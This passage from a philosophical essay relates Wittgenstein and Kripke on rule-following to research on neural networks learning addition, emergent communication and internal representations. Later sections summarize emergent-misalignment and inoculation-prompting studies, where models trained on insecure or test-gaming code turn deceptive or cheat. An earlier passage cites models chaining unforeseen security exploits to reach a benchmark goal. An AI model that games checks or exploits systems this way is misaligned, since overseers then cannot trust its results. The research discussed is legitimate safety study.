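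The attitude seems to matter more for some words than for others. A listener who refuses to guess what a friend means by "melancholic euphoria" may never find out. But a model that answers 115 to 68 + 57 has made a mistake, whether or not anyone trusts it or feels close to it.

### Two agents and seven signals

If networks have difficulty taking part in a human practice, they might develop one of their own. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small networks, called agents, that began with no language. At the start of each game, each agent receives a number (0, 1 or 2) that its partner can't see. At each of the game's ten steps, both agents have to choose actions that depend on both numbers, and each can send one of six tokens or stay silent. They share a reward for choosing correctly, but the training doesn't specify what any token should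 stand for.

After training, the agents used the tokens to tell each other their numbers. They chose the right action for their partner's number 91% of the time with messages and 33% of the time without them, which is no better than guessing. The researchers ran the training ten times, and no two runs produced the same code. At the first step, a token from its own partner raised an agent's chance of identifying the number from 33% to 80%. Tokens from agents in other runs made almost no difference on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations they made performance worse. Agents from different runs are a little like the cat and dog networks with swapped labels, except that no engineer arranged the difference between their codes.

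Wu and Xiao relate this to Wittgenstein's discussion of a private language in *Philosophical Investigations* §258, where someone writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. He cannot tell whether he is using the sign correctly or only thinks he is, and Wittgenstein concludes that one cannot talk about "right" here. The agents' tokens also concern something that only the sender has seen, but if the sender uses the wrong token, the receiver will probably act wrongly and both will lose reward. Wu and Xiao conclude that the task provides a practice in which correct use differs from incorrect use. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) makes a similar claim about two communicating agents. It treats each agent's partner as the other people that Wittgenstein's argument requires, and the agents' shared training and goal as a form of life.

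The receiver supplies a check that the diarist lacks, but it is the training program that uses this check, by changing the weights when reward is low. Nothing so far suggests that either agent regards a token as wrong. Honeybees dance to tell one another where flowers are, and a bee that dances badly may send the others to an empty field, but it doesn't follow that bees have a norm for dancing. Wu and Xiao say that whether their agents follow a rule or merely act in accordance with it depends on one's philosophical commitments.

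Fenoglio goes further and holds that exchanges between machines do not count as communication unless a person eventually takes them up. It is hard to see why a human reader should make this difference. If a token goes astray, the receiver will choose the wrong action even if nobody reads the record. The agents seem to need some way of treating a failure as a failure themselves.

### What would count as treating an output as mistaken

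Wu and Xiao found something close to this when they let each agent see a copy of the last token it had sent. A quarter of the time, noise replaced the token with a random one. Speaking carried a small penalty, so agents had reason to stay silent unless a message would help. When the copy showed that noise had changed its token, the sender became about 12 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step, while its partner's behaviour hardly changed.

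From the sender's internal state, the researchers could read which token it had chosen with perfect accuracy, but which token had gone out with only 75% accuracy. So the sender seems to compare the copy with the token it had chosen. When the copies came from a different game, agents learned to ignore them. The sender's response to a mismatch also depended on whether a repair was still useful. After a mismatch at step 1, the sender was 36 percentage points more likely to send a message, and its next message improved the partner's accuracy by 25 points. By step 3, when the partner could usually identify the number already, these effects had fallen to about 3 points and 1 point.

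The agent does detect that something went wrong with its own message and responds, much as a speaker might on noticing that they have been misheard. But the standard is the token the agent chose, so it has no way to discover that it chose the wrong token for its number. In making that choice, it is still in the position of Wittgenstein's diarist, for whom whatever seems right is right.

To treat its own choice as mistaken, a network would have to judge it by something other than the choice itself. Suppose a language model writes that 68 + 57 is 115, then changes its answer to 125 when a user asks whether it is sure. This is weak evidence that the model treats 115 as a mistake, because some models change their answers whenever anyone questions them. The user could check for this by questioning 125 too. It would be better evidence if the model went back over its work without being asked, found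 that it had forgotten to carry the 1, and then looked for the same slip in the other sums on the page. It would then be treating the error as a departure from a way of adding that also applies to other sums.

The hardest test is one in which the reward and the right answer differ. Suppose a model is trained with a faulty checker that rewards the answer 5 for 68 + 57. If the model has come to treat the reward as its standard, it will answer 5 as soon as it discovers that 5 is rewarded. Fenoglio mentions an incident from July 2026 that shows how far models can go in this direction. Models pursuing a narrow benchmark goal reached it by combining security exploits that nobody had foreseen. A model that treats addition as its standard would answer 125, forgo the reward, and report that the checker was broken.

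Such a model would meet the requirement to respond to correction about as well as a good pupil does. But the training program would keep making 125 less likely after each attempt, because its calculation doesn't use the model's report. The model's objection would affect its training only if the developers read the report and repaired the checker. The model would then have successfully disputed a correction, with people's help.

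## Which rule a trained network has learned

A model that answers 125 even when a faulty checker rewards 5 seems to treat addition as its standard. But training supplies only examples, and any finite list of sums fits infinitely many rules besides addition. Researchers can try to identify the rule a network has learned by testing it on sums unlike those in its training, or by examining the calculation inside it. Addition suits both methods because everyone agrees on the correct answers to new sums.

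### Sums longer than any in training

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) treat a network's training examples as the counterpart of the sums Anna has already done. They look for a point where the network's answers depart from addition as the numbers get longer, just as Kripke's quus gives different answers from plus once either number reaches 57. The same rule applies to six-digit and seven-digit numbers, so a network that has learned it from six-digit sums should also be able to add seven-digit numbers.

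In one study, researchers took six language models, with about 125 million to 7 billion weights, and trained each further on 50,000 sums. They then tested the models on new sums, some with numbers of the trained lengths and some with longer numbers, and counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. The largest model, Lucie-7B, had trained on numbers of up to 30 digits. It got 98.6% of new sums right at those lengths, but only 13.6% when the numbers were one or two digits longer. The two oldest models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, got only about a third of the new sums right even at the trained lengths.

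Barman and colleagues tried six remedies, three of them on addition. One splits the numbers into columns and has a separate part of the network write the answer, starting with the units digit. Another adds signals about each number's size and digits to the ordinary text, and trains the model to keep track of things such as carries. The third labels each digit with its column. The table compares these remedies with ordinary training.

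| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Right at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, ordinary | 6 digits | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M, columns | 6 digits | 99% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, number signals | 15 digits | 98% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
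| Qwen3-0.6B, column labels | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| Lucie-7B, number signals | 30 digits | 99% | 34% | 8% |

The researchers tested the other three remedies on a simpler task, deciding whether all the numbers in a list are positive. They told a model with 70 billion weights to assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first negative number. They also trained small networks to write down their answer so far after each number, and changed the formula a network uses to weigh the parts of its input. These remedies helped with longer lists, but accuracy still collapsed once the lists got long enough.

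### A missing rule or a missing column

A clerk who adds two 30-digit numbers in her head will probably lose her place, but we don't conclude that she means something other than addition by "plus". Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows how to do, from performance, what she manages on a given occasion. Similarly, a network's failure on long sums shows that it lacks the rule only if a limit of memory or format doesn't explain the failure.

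Accumulated slips would not explain why Lucie-7B's accuracy falls by 85 percentage points just past the longest numbers in its training. If the clerk makes a mistake in one column out of every hundred, she will get about 74% of 30-digit sums right and 73% of 31-digit sums. Barman and colleagues likewise expect problems of performance to cause a gradual decline, and they take the sudden drop as a sign that the networks learned regularities tied to the trained lengths.

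Longer sums don't have to take more memory, either. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) describes a 1984 lecture in which Kripke explained that a machine with a fixed amount of storage can add numbers of any length, though it cannot multiply them. If it receives the digits column by column from the right, it has to remember only the carry. But a language model usually writes its answer from the left. To write the first digit of 999,999 + 1, it must already have worked out the carries from all the other columns. This makes the task harder, but it can't fully explain the failures on longer sums, because the networks that wrote the units first also failed at three or four extra digits.

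The columns may be a bigger problem. A model trained on 20-digit numbers has had no practice with a 21st column, much as a pupil who has always used paper with six ruled columns might not know where to put a seventh digit. Labelling the columns raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 0% to 34% on numbers three or four digits longer than any in its training, although the labels give no information about carrying. This suggests that much of the original failure came from difficulty lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires both representing longer numbers and adding them, and that they haven't fully separated these abilities.

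It is also unclear whether such a limit would excuse the network. Some philosophers say that a person can have a disposition to follow a rule even if something stops it from showing, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, object that some of the obstacles to following a rule are relatively permanent and internal to the person. A network's trouble with a 21st column is likewise in its weights, whereas the foam is separate from the glass. The objection applies to people too, since their brains are finite. But the clerk can overcome her limit by adding on paper, so it seems fair to let a network write out its steps too.

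### Writing out the steps

Barman and colleagues did this with larger models. They told the models to add the last digits and the carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits and repeat, recording every step. Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. This decline is closer to the clerk's. If the model were equally likely to make an error on any digit, 90% accuracy on five-digit sums would become 48% on 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%, a steeper drop than the same calculation would predict.

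However, Qwen3-32B mostly didn't get its answers from the steps it recorded. With five-digit numbers, it got 90 sums right but recorded correct steps for only 24 of them. Across all the tests, about half the carries it recorded were right, which it could have matched by always writing 0 or always writing 1. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded a 0 for every digit of the result, and its steps give 100,000, but it then correctly answered 96,460. It clearly had some other way of adding these numbers, so its failure to follow the written procedure doesn't show that it couldn't add.

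The researchers also tested whether ten models, with 135 million to 70 billion weights, could form a general rule and apply it. They used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so the general formula for her earnings is (a − b − c) × d. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and then 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, so it earns (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = $3,485. Each model had to solve the second problem directly, write a formula for the first, and use its own formula to solve the second.

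Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the problems directly. With their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, a large difference that the direct scores did not show. Part of that difference may come from writing wrong formulas rather than from applying correct ones badly.

The researchers then changed the problems so that the largest number in each had 13 digits. The scores with formulas fell to 43.5% for Qwen3-32B and 2.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama still wrote the right formula for over 85% of the problems. These lower scores are weak evidence about whether the models understood the formulas, because Qwen3-32B did about as badly, at 45.3%, when it received the same values and solved the problems directly. A student who writes (a − b − c) × d and then gets a 13-digit multiplication wrong has still seen how the quantities are related.

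The tests also didn't use the models' full abilities. The researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, and none of the ten models was among the strongest of 2026. They accept that tools or other training methods might extend the range further, but say this would support their argument, because such aids add something that the examples alone don't provide. That is a fair point about examples, but people also use aids, such as squared paper, when they learn addition, and we still say they have learned it.

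### A network that adds on a circle

Testing a network on longer numbers only makes the finite list of examples longer. Looking inside the network might do more. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear early case in which researchers worked out a network's whole method. They trained a small one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means returning to 0 after 112. For example, 68 + 57 gives 12, because 125 − 113 = 12. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

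The network learned to add by turning through angles. In the simplest version of its method, the numbers from 0 to 112 lie around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 68 is at 216.6 degrees and 57 is at 181.6 degrees. Turning through both angles gives 398.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 38.2 degrees, the position of 12.

The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

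cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. From these results, the network calculates the following quantity for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but with steps of 3.19 degrees, the numbers on either side would score 0.998. The network instead uses five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large, and adds the results. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

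Nanda and colleagues also tracked how this method developed. In the first 1,400 passes through the examples, the network memorised them and did badly on other pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, its accuracy on both hardly changed, but the circle method was developing. The researchers could tell because removing the five frequencies from the network's output made its answers on the training examples increasingly worse. Then the memorised answers faded, and accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100%.

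Memorising the examples had already produced the right answers, so the examples alone did not cause this change. The training program also kept shrinking the weights, and the circle method works with smaller weights than memorising does. Without this pressure or a similar one, the network never learned to add new pairs. The pressure is a little like the pupil's natural way of taking an order, which also influences how he goes on from the same examples.

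During the middle stage, the network kept giving the same right answers to its training examples but increasingly used a different method to produce them. A sceptic who looked only at those answers would have missed the difference. The circle method also lets someone predict the network's answer to a pair it was not trained on.

In this case, researchers can also test all 12,769 pairs, so there is no untested pair on which the network might follow a variant of quus. But even a complete table of answers doesn't show which numbers the symbols stand for. If "1" stood for 2, "2" for 4, and so on, with every number doubled modulo 113, all the network's answers would still be right.

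*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 5, for instance, the powers of 2 with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 4 by 3, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3. The sum is 5, which counts as 1 because the exponents start again after 3, and 2 to the power 1 is 2. This is correct, since 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. According to the paper, the network's method had seemed less intelligible than the one used for addition only because researchers had analysed it with mathematics suited to addition. Turning around a circle can therefore be a way of adding or a step in multiplying, depending on which numbers people assign to the positions.

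### How language models add

Language models have to add in many more settings, and their methods are less tidy. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes in more detail the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One path roughly estimates the sum as near 92. The other gets the last digit, 5, from something like a memorised table, with an entry for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can reach the answer without carrying, although it outputs a description of carrying when asked how it added the numbers.

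The same table entry is active in texts that don't look like sums. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The volumes are annual, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the entry helps the model add even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

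Later research has found similar parts in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports signals in Llama 3.1 8B for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum. *a geometric calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, reports that a model working out a month can add 6 and 8 on several circles at once, including circles that repeat after 2, 5 and 10. This way of adding resembles the circle method, but Barman and colleagues cite research that describes language models' arithmetic as a bag of heuristics rather than a general procedure.

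Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked at what happens inside a model when it makes a mistake. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each involved adding three 10-digit numbers. To write a digit, the model needs the carry from the columns to the right. The researchers propose that it estimates this quantity:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is the whole-number part of Φ. If the next column adds up to 19, the one after it to 9 and the rest to 0, then Φ is 1.99 and the carry is 1. If the model slightly overestimated Φ, it would carry 2 instead of 1 and write a digit that is too high by 1. Mistakes were most common when Φ was close to a whole number, as this account predicts.

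Wen and colleagues could often read the right digit from the model's internal state even when it wrote the wrong one, and they used such information to correct many mistakes. This looks like a failure of performance rather than competence. But they trained their probe, the tool that reads the internal state, on the right answers, and it may extract information that the model itself cannot use. In another model, Barman and colleagues made the last digit of a sum much easier to read from the internal state (accuracy rose from 13% to 85%), but the model still failed at longer sums.

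### Whether a mechanism answers the sceptic

Saying that Qwen3-4B made a mistake assumes that it was adding. If the model always writes the digit with the highest score, it normally gives the same wrong answer whenever it gets the same sum. Someone could therefore say that it perfectly computes a different function, which matches addition except on those sums.

Kripke made a similar point about machines in his 1984 lecture. As Burgess explains it, a machine malfunctions only relative to the program people take it to be running. Suppose "nultiplication" gives the same results as multiplication up to some enormous number, and 0 after that. A calculator that breaks down before it reaches that number has malfunctioned on either description, but nothing in its physical workings determines which program it was supposed to follow. People rarely notice this problem because they know what the calculator's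 makers intended, but it would be harder to ignore if the calculator had fallen from the sky.

Nanda and colleagues also relied on such a standard. When they removed almost everything except the five frequencies from their network's output, its loss fell by 70%, which supports the view that the rest was not part of how it added. But the loss measures how far the output is from the right sums. If the task had been to reproduce the network's original scores exactly, the same change would have made its performance worse.

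The mechanism still rules out many alternatives to addition. The philosopher David Lewis replied to Kripke that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas following quus means doing something different. On his view, a person means addition because she has no intention to treat large numbers differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Boghossian's objection that it is not obvious what would make one mathematical function more natural than another. With a network, however, researchers can look for a part that treats large numbers differently. The circle method has no step that checks whether a number is at least 57. If the network answered 5 to 68 + 57, the cause would have to be something other than the method, such as a damaged chip. Lewis's reply works less well for a language model that uses a bag of heuristics, because such a model may treat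 different numbers differently.

The best answer seems to combine the mechanism with Millikan's account of purposes. Training kept the circle method because it produced the right sums with small weights. On Millikan's account, this gives the method a purpose, and so a standard by which an output can be wrong. Many rules fit the training pairs, but the explanation of why the method survived involves only turning through angles, with no exception for any pair. The mechanism therefore helps to decide between rules that the network's past left open. A sceptic could still ask what made the labels sums modulo 113. The people who prepared them meant addition, but Kripke's puzzle was originally about what makes it true that a person means addition.

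Kripke's own solution relies on correction by other people, which Barman and colleagues point out is missing when researchers test a model. Other people hold a speaker to a rule through an ongoing practice, whereas a model is tested only against "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". If the answer key says that 68 + 57 is 115, a model that answers 125 is marked wrong, with no chance to object. This matters less for addition than for borderline cups and bowls, because anyone can check the key by redoing the sum. Barman and colleagues add that even an ongoing practice settles only which answers are correct, not what ability produces them. A teacher who marks 96,460 correct can't tell from the answer whether the pupil carried the 1, turned around a circle or copied it from a neighbour.

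## Whether the route of learning shows in the result

A teacher who can't tell from an answer whether a pupil copied it from a neighbour may find out by seeing how the pupil does when the neighbour is away. Similarly, researchers can use different methods to produce networks that give the same answers, then look for differences in how the networks work inside or in what they learn afterwards.

Such experiments can show that different training causes different abilities. Suppose a woman learned to swim in a muddy river and still holds her head high out of the water. A coach might guess from this habit where she learned, because the habit is a causal trace of her past. But if lightning happened to create an exact duplicate of her, the duplicate would hold its head high too. The history claim is about cases like this, where the present state is the same and only the past differs. No measurement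 could decide whether only one of the two understood the word "river", because every measurement would come out the same for both.

The experiments bear more directly on Wittgenstein's remark in §6 that the same pointing, with different training, would have brought about a quite different understanding. That remark could be false. Learners might reach the same understanding whatever their training, because their own nature or the world they were learning about led them to it.

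### Two skulls

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing the colour of each point from its position. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and a program produced the next generation by altering the parents' networks, sometimes adding new units and connections. Nobody set a target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

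In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues started a network of the same layout from random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual training method. The two skulls look the same. Each network's only input is a point's position, so the researchers could also map what each unit does across the whole picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the maps are irregular patchworks, and the two sides don't match until the final layer.

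The researchers then varied one weight at a time. One weight in the bred network controlled how far the mouth opened, and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing any weight only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure "fractured", because it handles one regularity in several pieces, and "entangled", because features that should vary independently affect one another. They found the same contrast when they varied many weights at once in random directions, and with pictures of a butterfly and an apple.

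They suggest that the order of learning made the difference. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything looked like a skull, so later pictures inherited it. The other network was trained directly on the finished picture and learned each side separately. An earlier experiment they cite supports this. Researchers used the same breeding program but replaced people's choices with a finished picture as the target, and the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals.

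The difference also affects later learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained both kinds of network on only part of a picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, to make the mouth open and close again. After 30 rounds, the bred network still drew the rest of the face well, but the trained network's face had degraded. Both kinds of network did badly when they instead painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull.

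It is tempting to conclude that the bred network's past had become part of what it could do. But Lehman and Stanley also tested networks that had not learned their task at all. They built some by hand to compute the size of a number regardless of its sign, using

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

They compared these with networks that had learned the same function from examples. Using only positive numbers, they trained both kinds of network to gradually lower the slope from 1 to 0.25 and then raise it again. They repeated this cycle 20 times, then tested the networks on negative numbers. The hand-built networks forgot much less. Those networks had never learned the function, so their advantage must have come from how their weights were arranged.

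Researchers have also produced tidier internal structure by other methods. Lehman and Stanley trained new networks to treat points as similar when the bred network did, and these forgot less than ordinary trained networks in three of four tasks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the bred network's pattern of connections but retrained most of its weights, and the resulting internal structure was partly symmetric. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with AI models, and the resulting skull network was less fractured than the trained one but not as neatly organized as the original.

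Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the goal of gradient descent instead. A second network tried to compress the main network's internal activity into a few numbers, and training rewarded the main network both for drawing the butterfly and for having activity that was easy to compress. This made the main network's internals more regular, though not in every run. The method also helped networks learn division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible problems. With the most effective version, the typical network could solve the other half after 8,000 training steps, compared with 98,000 without the method.

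An unplanned search guided by people is therefore one of several causes of well-organised internal structure. The skull experiment still gives a reason not to judge what a learner has acquired from its answers alone. The two networks gave the same colour at every point, yet only one could easily be taught to open the skull's mouth. Neither has the concept of a skull, since each draws a single picture. But if having a concept includes being able to extend it to new cases, two learners' agreement on old cases is not enough to show that they have acquired the same concept.

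### Adding by slices

Networks that learn from the same sums can also end up adding by different methods. One method, called the Clock, is to add by turning through angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks similar to the one that used the Clock often add in another way.

A clock face shows how this works. The midpoint of a straight line between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 from the centre, as does the midpoint for 9 and 5. The midpoint for 12 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. These pairs all add up to 2 on a clock, and their midpoints are all on the line through 1 and 7. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, a little like finding the right slice of a pizza. The method fails for 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the face, which is on every line. The network handles such pairs by combining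 several circles.

The method a network learned depended on its width and on the strength of its attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. A small change in either could switch a network from one method to the other. Because the networks differed while their training examples stayed the same, the result is little help in understanding the effects of teaching. It does show that networks can learn different methods from the same examples and still reach the right answers.

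*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of a single procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8, although either remainder alone leaves several candidates. In both kinds of network, each group of units similarly narrows the sum down to several roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups pick out one. Whether the networks learned the same thing therefore depends on how closely one describes what they do, just as we say that two children can both add even if one uses her fingers and the other an abacus.

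### The same code for a different reason

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 comes closer to Wittgenstein's remark, because it changed the setting while keeping what the learner was taught to produce much the same. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how they fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further on a narrow set of examples, in this case answers containing computer code with security flaws. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not give such toxic answers, nor did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

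The contrast resembles the builders' lessons in the *Brown Book*, where pointing to three slabs can teach either "slab" or "three". Flawed code is an example of deceiving someone when the user didn't ask for it, but an example of helping when a teacher did. The models seem to have generalized from the deception in the first case and from the help in the second.

Later studies confirm the main effect in large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked models from four families eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and found that training on insecure code made the answers worse in all four. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), this kind of training raised GPT-4o's score on a test of deception by 23 percentage points. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found the effect consistently in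 only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

The educational control examples were also less harmless than they first appeared. In another study cited there, models trained on them behaved somewhat worse than models with no such training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that training can tie bad conduct to features of the examples, such as an educational framing. On this account, a model can still learn the bad conduct from educational examples, but shows it only in conversations that resemble them.

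The experiment supports the claim that the setting in which something is done affects what a learner takes it to be an example of. Wittgenstein's account requires at least that much to be true of children. It would be a stretch to say that the models acquired different concepts of insecure code, since a programmer who hides security flaws in a client's software understands what a security flaw is as well as one who writes them for a class.

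### Asking for what one doesn't want

Two research groups turned this effect into a training method in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. The training examples include an instruction to show an unwanted trait, and the trainer removes the instruction when using the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for other questions too. But if every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. If the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish but without capitals.

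The training calculation suggests why this happens, since the push on a word's score weakens as the word's probability approaches the target. If the instruction has already raised the probability of a Spanish word from about 0.02 to 0.95, the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, but it still has to learn about capitals. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, based on how surprising the examples are to the model, and think it also explains why the educational requests worked.

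The effect depended on the meaning of the instruction. A sentence saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors prevented most of the spread from insecure code to general bad conduct, but a placebo sentence with very similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

Another of their experiments varied what a model had learned beforehand. They first taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capitals that began with "You are Bob". This worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, though it hadn't worked before the model learned about Bob. The corresponding sentence about Alice had a weaker effect. The same training can therefore have different results depending on what the model has already learned, much as pointing to a colour sample helps only a pupil who knows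 what samples are for.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings. In one, they trained a model on programs that passed a visible test by storing its answer and failed on anything else. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to write code that worked only on the visible test made the model cheat less once the instruction was removed. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions did much worse, so the benefit did not come simply from changing the prompt between training and testing.

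The method is sensitive to wording, however. When models learned to agree with users' answers, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond", which a person would hardly notice, made it much less effective. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker in place of an ordinary instruction. Prompts containing the marker later brought back the bad behavior, often even when they negated the marker. English synonyms for it often had the same effect, which suggests that the model had learned more than a reaction to a single marker. But its response to the negated prompts suggests that it hadn't fully understood the sentences containing the marker.

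These experiments vary what each example illustrates, but they don't test whether learners do better when also given reasons. Tan and colleagues cite research that comes closer. Removing explanatory context from the training data made one model cheat more, and other researchers improved a model's behaviour by adding explanatory descriptions early in its training. But a description of an answer is not a reason for it. A more direct test would train one copy of a model on sums alone, another on the same sums with an explanation of carrying, and a third on the sums with equally long but irrelevant remarks. If only the explained sums helped the model add longer numbers, the reasons would have made a causal difference. Further tests would be needed to show that the model gave its answers for those reasons.

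### Different routes to the same neighbours

Other evidence suggests that networks trained differently become alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models move towards a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Its evidence includes comparisons between models trained on pictures and models trained on text.

Researchers can't compare these models' internal states number by number, because the models have different units, but they can compare which items each model represents similarly. They give photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then list, for each photograph and each caption, the ten or so others whose internal states are closest to its own. If a photograph of a beagle is closest to photographs of other hounds, and its caption, "a beagle on a lawn", is closest to the captions for those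 same photographs, the two models have the same neighbours for that item. Huh and colleagues found that larger models shared more neighbours.

But such a score can be high by chance, especially if researchers compare many layers of each model and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they shuffled the pairs to see how similar the models would look by chance. After the correction, larger models still shared more neighbours, but most of the trend in measures of overall arrangement disappeared. The models placed the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

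Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed the overall trend, because it was applied to the best match across layers. They conclude that whether the whole arrangement converges is still open. They also find that the training procedure and goal determine which kinds of similarity reliably appear between separately trained models, so the route of learning still affects how far models converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus about what models converge to.

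When models trained on pictures and models trained on text agree about which things are neighbours, that is good evidence that rather different training can produce similar ways of sorting things. This favours the view that learning causes understanding, but that something else could cause it instead. But the models' training differed less than the contrast between pictures and text suggests, because the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions had learned to tell dogs from cats in much the same way. Davidson could add that the photographs and the text both came from dealings with real dogs. Testing his view by experiment would require a network whose training had no such connection to dogs, and even if that network sorted dogs perfectly, he would still deny that it meant anything by "dog".

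Convergence also doesn't determine what a model's words mean. The two networks trained with "cat" and "dog" swapped have the same neighbours for every photograph, since their earlier layers are identical, but one of them outputs "dog" for cats. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that two models may agree because both track something that merely correlates with what we take them to represent, just as a bird that responds to monarch butterflies may also respond to viceroys. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses its internal states in a task, which would at least show which differences affect what it does.

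### What the experiments leave to argue about

A request, an earlier lesson or the order of learning can change how a network generalizes from its examples, and the change may not be visible from its answers alone. Someone who thinks training is part of what a learner acquires can therefore fairly claim that lessons are not just different ways of delivering the same content. These effects make Wittgenstein's remark more plausible as a claim about what lessons cause, but they don't show that the lessons are part of the understanding they produce.

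Someone who thinks that learning is only a cause of concepts can point out that every difference in these experiments was a difference in the networks' state when the researchers tested them. A copy of the bred skull network would resist forgetting just as well as the original. But this shows only that resistance to forgetting depends on a network's present state. Reaching the same conclusion about meaning requires the further premise that meaning is an ability of that kind, which Davidson and Millikan deny.

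If every route of learning left a distinct trace in the weights, two networks with the same weights would almost always have the same past. The dispute over the history claim would then rarely affect how we describe a real network. It matters more when different routes lead to the same weights, as when an engineer trains a copy of a compiled adder that already makes no mistakes and the training leaves its weights unchanged.

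## Whether trained systems only reproduce patterns in their data

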